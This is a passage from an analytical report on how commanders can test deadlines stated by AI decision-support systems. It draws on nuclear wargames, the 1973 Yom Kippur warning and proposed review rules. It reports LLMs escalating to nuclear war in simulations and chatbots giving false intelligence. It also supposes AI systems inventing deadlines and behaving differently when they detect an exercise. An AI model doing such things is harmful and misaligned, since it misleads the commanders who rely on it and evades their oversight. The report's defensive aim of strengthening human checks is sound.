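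Hackenburg and colleagues studied online volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake, and did not test warnings, deadlines or military officers. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show what it can do when asked, but are not evidence that a decision-support system would try to talk a commander into acting.

### Whether the reason for a deadline matters

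No published study appears to have compared how people respond to physically grounded and model-asserted deadlines. Everyone in the crisis thesis had the same time limit, and the timers in the puzzle experiments weren't tied to any event. Payne's prompts come closest to a comparison. In the resource race, permits expire on a known date, though this is a legal deadline rather than a physical one. In the first-strike scenario, the window is inferred from intelligence about the opponent's plans. GPT-5.2 escalated further in the first-strike games, but there it faced annihilation rather than the loss of some mineral deposits.

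A fair comparison would keep the danger and the number of minutes the same and change only the reason for the deadline. One group of officers could be told that an aircraft will be within firing range in ten minutes at its present speed, and another that the aircraft is already in range and an AI system predicts it will fire in ten minutes. The officers might question the AI's deadline more closely, or they might treat any countdown alike, as the puzzle-solvers' response to a recommended time limit suggests. The study would need about 290 officers in each group to reliably detect a difference between 20 percent of one group choosing to fire and 30 percent of the other.

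The first-strike games also show how an inferred deadline can come true because people believe it. Believing that an enemy is about to strike can give the enemy a reason to do it, although believing in a missile that doesn't exist can't put one in the air. Payne's prompt is the same for both sides, so each model was apparently told that the other was about to attack, and each side's preparations then seemed to confirm the warning. In one game, Claude's reasoning included the possibility that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini played the scenario against each other, they reached all-out nuclear war by the fourth or fifth turn.

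## How a commander can test a stated deadline and act on it

A commander who sees a countdown has no time to inspect the software that produced it. But staff can ask where the time came from, and five questions will usually show whether it rests on measurements or on a guess about what people will do:

1. What event ends the window? A missile landing, a launcher driving away and a permission expiring can all produce the same countdown, but only the missile hurts anyone when it reaches zero.
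2. Which quantities fix the time? They may be a distance and a speed, or an average of past departures. Sometimes nobody can name any.
3. Who measured those quantities, and can someone recompute the answer without the system? An officer with a calculator and a telephone line to the radar crew is a better check than a second screen showing the same data.
4. Which premise concerns intent? Most deadlines have one, if only the assumption that an approaching aircraft means to attack.
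5. What should be visible soon if the claim is true? Staff should name the sign, and the time by which it should appear, before they look for it. Otherwise they can easily treat whatever they find as confirmation.

For a ballistic missile due to land in 20 minutes, staff could check the deadline by identifying the missile's range and speed, asking satellite and radar crews for their readings, and looking up the flight time in a table. For an attack predicted at dawn, the only quantities behind the deadline may be probabilities inside a model. In both cases, staff have to get their answers from people and instruments rather than from the system's own explanation.

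### A strike within 40 minutes

Suppose that at 14:00, during a stand-off between two countries, a decision-support system reports a 70 percent chance that enemy missile launchers will leave their base at 14:40, and recommends a strike before they disperse. The commander would use a ship's cruise missiles, which have to fly 200 km at 250 metres per second. The flight takes about 13 minutes, and the crew needs about 7 more to prepare. The commander therefore has to decide by 14:20, 20 minutes after the report.

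By 14:05 the staff might have these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What event ends the window? | The launchers leave. Nothing lands on anyone at 14:40. |
| Which quantities fix the time? | A satellite image shows crews starting to load at 13:35. In six earlier exercises, launchers left an average of 65 minutes after loading began. |
| Who measured them, and can someone recompute the answer? | The analyst who read the image confirms it by telephone. An officer finds the six records and gets the same average, but the times ranged from 45 to 120 minutes. |
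| Which premise concerns intent? | The crews are loading because they mean to leave. They may only be practising. |
| What should be visible soon? | Escort vehicles at the gate. A drone can look by 14:15. |

This is a mixed window. The satellite measured the loading, and anyone can check the cruise missiles' flight time, but 14:40 is only an average. If the launchers do leave, the six exercises suggest a time between 14:20 and 15:35.

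Five minutes is not enough to find out whether the crews intend to leave, or whether they are preparing an attack or expecting one. If the staff had found no image and no records, they would have had good reason to ignore the deadline on the screen, but they still couldn't have concluded that the launchers were staying.

### When acting now is better than waiting

Let q be the chance that the deadline is real, meaning that the event is coming at about the stated time and that acting later would be worse. Let M be the loss from missing a real deadline, and F the loss from acting on a false one. A commander who waits loses M with probability q, and one who acts loses F with probability 1 − q. Acting now is better when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which is the same as

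*q > F / (F + M)*

q has to exceed 80 percent if F is four times M, but only 20 percent if M is four times F. This threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so the commander only has to estimate how many times worse one mistake would be than the other.

Striking another country's missiles could start an unplanned war, so suppose F is four times M in the launcher example. The system's 70 percent is then too low to justify a strike, but what the drone sees could raise it. Suppose escort vehicles appear at the gate before 80 percent of departures and on 10 percent of other occasions. If the drone sees them, the chance that the launchers are leaving rises to 95 percent and the commander should strike. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 34 percent.

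Striking at once would carry an average loss of 1.2M, and waiting without looking would carry 0.7M. Waiting for the drone and following its evidence lowers the average loss to 0.26M, which comes from a 14 percent chance of letting real targets escape and a 3 percent chance of the much worse mistake of striking launchers that were staying.

The drone helps only because it can report before 14:20. If the screen had given 14:20 as the time of departure, the commander would have had to decide immediately. An invented deadline would be most effective if it passed just before the quickest check could finish, so staff should work out before a crisis how long each check takes.

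The value of q also depends on how much staff trust the system, not only on the percentage it displays. Suppose the system displays 90 percent, but staff see a one in five chance that its estimate is worthless, and without the system they would put the chance at 20 percent. Then q is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76 percent, so their doubt about the system is enough to rule out the strike.

The losses are as easy to distort as the probability. If an adviser persuaded the commander that F was only twice M, the threshold would fall to 67 percent, and the original probability of 70 percent would then justify a strike. It is safer for the commander to settle the ratio before a countdown starts.

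M also has to account for the harm of acting when the deadline is real. A strike might destroy the launchers but also bring a third country into the war. If that leaves the commander no better off than waiting would, M is zero or negative, and the strike isn't justified even if the deadline is certain to be real.

### Reversible steps

A commander often has options between striking and waiting. Staff can request another sensor reading, warn the adversary that they have seen its preparations, or move their own aircraft out of reach and bring them back if the deadline proves false.

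Suppose that moving the aircraft causes a loss of one-twentieth of M but halves the loss if the launchers escape, because they would then have fewer targets to hit. With F still four times M, moving the aircraft is better than simply waiting when q is above 10 percent, and better than striking when q is below about 88 percent. This reversible step is therefore the best choice over most of the range, and the commander can see that with only a rough estimate of q.

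With enough warning, the United States could relocate threatened bombers but not missiles in fixed silos, according to Chambers and colleagues.

Reversible steps can also do harm. An adversary that sees aircraft dispersing may take this as preparation for an attack and set its own deadline for acting. A warning can reveal how staff learned of the preparations, and every false alarm makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

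### The warning of October 1973

A commander who rejects every deadline that rests on intent will eventually reject a true one. On 5 October 1973 Zvi Zamir, the head of the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, met a source, Ashraf Marwan, in London. Marwan was the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a close adviser to his successor, Anwar Sadat. According to the resulting report, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, Marwan said that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day "towards evening". He put the chance at 99 percent, leaving one percent for Sadat to change his mind.

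The date depended on Sadat's intentions, which he had kept very secret. He had told his National Security Council that he would soon break the ceasefire, but not when. But the report included details that others could check, though none gave the hour of the attack. Egyptian warships were to leave for Tobruk in Libya 36 hours before the attack, and airliners due in Cairo were to fly to Libya 24 hours before it. Marwan said that this had already happened, and that empty planes had left passengers behind in London and Munich. A call to either airport could have tested that claim.

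According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Prime Minister Golda Meir heard the news at 3:50 a.m. on 6 October. She met her military advisers just after eight. David Elazar, the chief of staff, wanted an extensive mobilisation of the reserves and set out the advantages of a pre-emptive strike. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted only a partial mobilisation and opposed the strike.

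Meir approved the larger mobilisation so that Israel would be in the best possible position if war came. She put off the decision on the strike, which in practice meant refusing it. She also promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, and suggested that Washington talk to the Egyptians and the Soviets. At noon Dayan told the cabinet that war would begin at 18:00, and Meir said it might be 16:00. The sirens sounded at 14:00, while the cabinet was still meeting.

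With q at 99 percent, F would have to be at least 99 times M to justify waiting. But Meir refused the strike because she feared that Israel would be blamed for starting the war and lose American support, not because she doubted the warning. That could have happened even if the warning was true. She thought striking first might leave Israel worse off than being attacked first, so more certainty would not have changed her decision. Mobilising carried much less of this risk.

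The Jerusalem Post argues that the warning probably saved the Golan Heights, although the attack time it gave was wrong by four hours. Mobilisation began at about 9 a.m., and the first reserve tanks reached the Heights at about 10:30 that night. The Syrians almost completely destroyed this small force within minutes, but it stopped their advance in that sector. If mobilisation had begun only when the sirens sounded, the same tanks would have arrived at about 3:30 the next morning. Even with their help, much of the southern Golan had fallen by dawn. These timings make the newspaper's argument plausible but do not prove it.

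Israel lost four hours to the mistaken time and about five to its own deliberation. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* says that the warning arrived ten hours before the fighting and that mobilisation began some five hours later. *The Effect of Venomous Relationships and Problematic Orders* adds that nobody passed the warning to field units in Sinai and on the Golan.

Zamir had also reported Egyptian plans to attack in May 1973, but no attack came. In Defense News' *40 Years Later*, he regrets the premature report, which led to a partial call-up of reserves and gave his detractors grounds to discount later warnings. The call-up was sensible and reversible, but it damaged trust in the source whose warning mattered in October.

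Israel's leaders had much better evidence that an attack was coming than of when it would start. They could have accepted Marwan's main claim and still prepared for an attack at any time that day. A commander can treat an AI system's warning the same way, by acting on the threat while assuming that the stated time may be too early or too late.

### Defences that cannot wait for review

A ship's captain who has 31 seconds to decide can't spend five minutes asking five questions. Even when each decision allows more time, there may be too many decisions to question each one. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, of the US Army War College, argue that human approval will ruin defences that have to work at machine speed. Each delay makes the next recommendation more out of date, so small pauses add up until the system is reacting to conditions that have already changed.

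They expect overloaded officers to keep only nominal control. Officers may approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the system proposes, or change its settings without permission. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, who spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human". Another officer spoke of 36,000 targets waiting, which would take one person 3,000 hours at five minutes each.

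The settings that officers might change include the time allowed for a response. A countdown could then be wrong because a tired officer had lengthened it to clear a backlog. If there were still time, a commander would discover this by asking which quantities determine the deadline.

The argument is persuasive about volume, but Hill and Gerras offer little evidence that removing people would produce better decisions. The Lavender interviews show people deferring to a machine, but show no defence failing because someone paused. The argument also doesn't cover a single strike on a missile base, where five minutes of questions would use only a quarter of the decision time.

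The ship's captain has to ask the questions before the missile appears. The captain can decide which speeds, heights and headings justify firing automatically, and can have engineers test the system against recorded tracks of airliners and friendly aircraft. Staff can then spend their review time on decisions where F is large, and let the system handle cases where a mistake would waste only an interceptor.

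### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a legal minimum delay of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The advocacy group bases this minimum on studies of drivers who resume control of automated cars. Drivers need at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the situation, and they continue to gain useful understanding up to about seven seconds.

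The upper limit comes from combat-identification research, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification significantly worse. That research measured the effect of old data, so it is weak evidence of how long an officer can usefully think while the data stay current. Five seconds is a reasonable minimum for noticing what is on a screen, but the evidence doesn't show that it is enough for judging a target.

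The rule would stop a machine from firing the instant it made a recommendation and would give an operator a chance to catch an obvious mistake. It would not help with the launcher message, because a 40-minute deadline already allows far more than five seconds. An officer could wait the full five seconds and still approve a strike based on an invented departure time.

The proposal exempts defences against incoming munitions, such as systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, because physics sets their engagement window. The exemption is sensible because a five-second pause would make many of these systems useless. But it depends on identifying the target as a munition, and software will often do that. In 2003 a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, an error that might have put the aircraft in the exempt category.

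Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that its main example, the Tornado, doesn't prove five seconds would have saved the aircrew. It says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, while the British accident summary gives about one minute for the decision. In either case, the operator needed a correct classification or another view of the airspace more than a few extra seconds. Commanders could also waive the five-second minimum for operational need, and they would be most likely to do so in the fast-moving situations it is meant for.

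### Separating evidence from judgement

American intelligence agencies already have rules that match several of the five questions. *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015) requires analysts to distinguish information from their assumptions and judgements. They must state any assumption the argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change their conclusion.

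The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. When F is four times M, the threshold for acting is 80 percent, so a commander who reads only "likely" should not strike.

Under these rules, the launcher message might say that crews began loading at 13:35, according to a satellite image. It would add that analysts assume the crews are following the routine of six earlier exercises, and that the launchers will likely leave within two hours. It would also say that analysts will consider a departure unlikely if no escort vehicles have appeared by 14:15. The message has no countdown, and it gives commanders what they need to question the 14:40 estimate.

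These rules would expose a guess presented as a measurement. They would also help reveal an omitted explanation, because analysts must consider plausible alternatives. But they govern how analysts present a claim, and a system could follow the format with invented contents. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo circulated after an analyst put it into the standard intelligence report format.

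The standards apply to intelligence agencies' analytic products, which may not include a recommendation that an operations staff gets directly from its own software. The standards are also vague about confidence levels. National Intelligence University found that agencies had struggled to use these levels consistently because the 2007 version never defined them. The 2015 version describes what confidence may be based on, but not how much evidence makes it "high".

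### Reducing the pressure to decide

A commander who can't find out whether a deadline is real may still be able to make it matter less. Chambers and colleagues list four ways to relieve time pressure on a president: provide more time, use the available time better, reduce the perceived need to decide quickly, and remove the option of deciding quickly.

Reducing the perceived need is the most useful of these against an invented deadline, because it works even if nobody realizes the deadline is false. If more of a country's forces can survive an attack, it loses less by waiting. In the rule above, halving M raises the threshold for acting from 80 percent to 89 percent. Chambers and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize forces and communications that could survive a first strike, and recommend preserving the option of a mobile version of new land-based missiles.

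Chambers and colleagues also suggest developing more non-nuclear weapons that are ready at short notice, though they add that adversaries might respond by expanding their nuclear forces. Such weapons would reduce F, since a mistaken conventional strike would normally do less damage than a nuclear one. But halving F lowers the threshold from 80 to 67 percent, so commanders would be justified in acting on weaker warnings and would make more false strikes.

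Proposals for using time better include a handbook for nuclear crises, regular exercises for senior advisers and more reliable conference lines. The handbook would set out in advance which decisions might arise and what information each would need. This would help staff notice a deadline that arrived without that information. It would help less against a false deadline that closely followed an expected scenario, and someone with access to the handbook would know what to imitate.

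Earlier warning would make it easier to say which signs should appear soon. During the Cold War, American watch teams followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces so they could recognise a departure from it. Chambers and colleagues say this attention has declined and propose rebuilding it to get earlier warning. They think false alarms at this stage would do limited harm because early signs should start planning, not an attack. That holds as long as the people reading the signs respond only by planning and the adversary doesn't see the planning and misread it.

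One of their recommendations, that conference procedures should not pressure a president to make a decision, applies directly to screens. In the puzzle experiments, a timer alone made people hurry, and a large countdown in a command centre could do the same. A display could instead show a range of times, with the evidence for the earliest and the latest.

Removing the option of a quick launch would prevent a false deadline from causing a launch. Chambers and colleagues reject this, largely because it would weaken deterrence. A side that took its missiles off alert might also give an adversary a reason to strike before the missiles were ready again. Their objection is about nuclear forces, though, and a commander could still require a second sensor reading before any strike on a parked launcher and lose little by doing so.

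### Training with false deadlines

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to teach operators, commanders and technical staff how decision-support systems fail. They also want engineers to test the systems under time pressure in realistic simulations. CSET recommends exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and an officer in each unit to record AI incidents. Staff could also use those records to find deadlines that have passed, which they need to score a system.

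An exercise could also plant false deadlines without telling participants which ones are false. Some could come from a forged radar track and others from an exaggerated reading of real troop movements. Instructors would see whether anyone asked where a deadline came from and how long the answer took. There is some reason to expect this to work, since a single earlier failure stopped most participants in the nuclear crisis experiment from following a bad recommendation. Nobody has shown how long that caution would last in a headquarters, or whether practice with a forged track would help officers doubt an invented account of an enemy's plans.

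Planted failures test the people more than the system. The system might detect that it is in an exercise and produce no false deadlines of its own, and the instructors may plant only the kinds of error they already know about.

Training can also make officers too suspicious. If they expect a trick in every exercise, they can get a perfect score on the false deadlines by rejecting everything, but they would also have rejected Marwan's warning. Exercises should therefore include true warnings that give the wrong hour or come from a source that looks weak, and instructors should count rejecting one as a failure.
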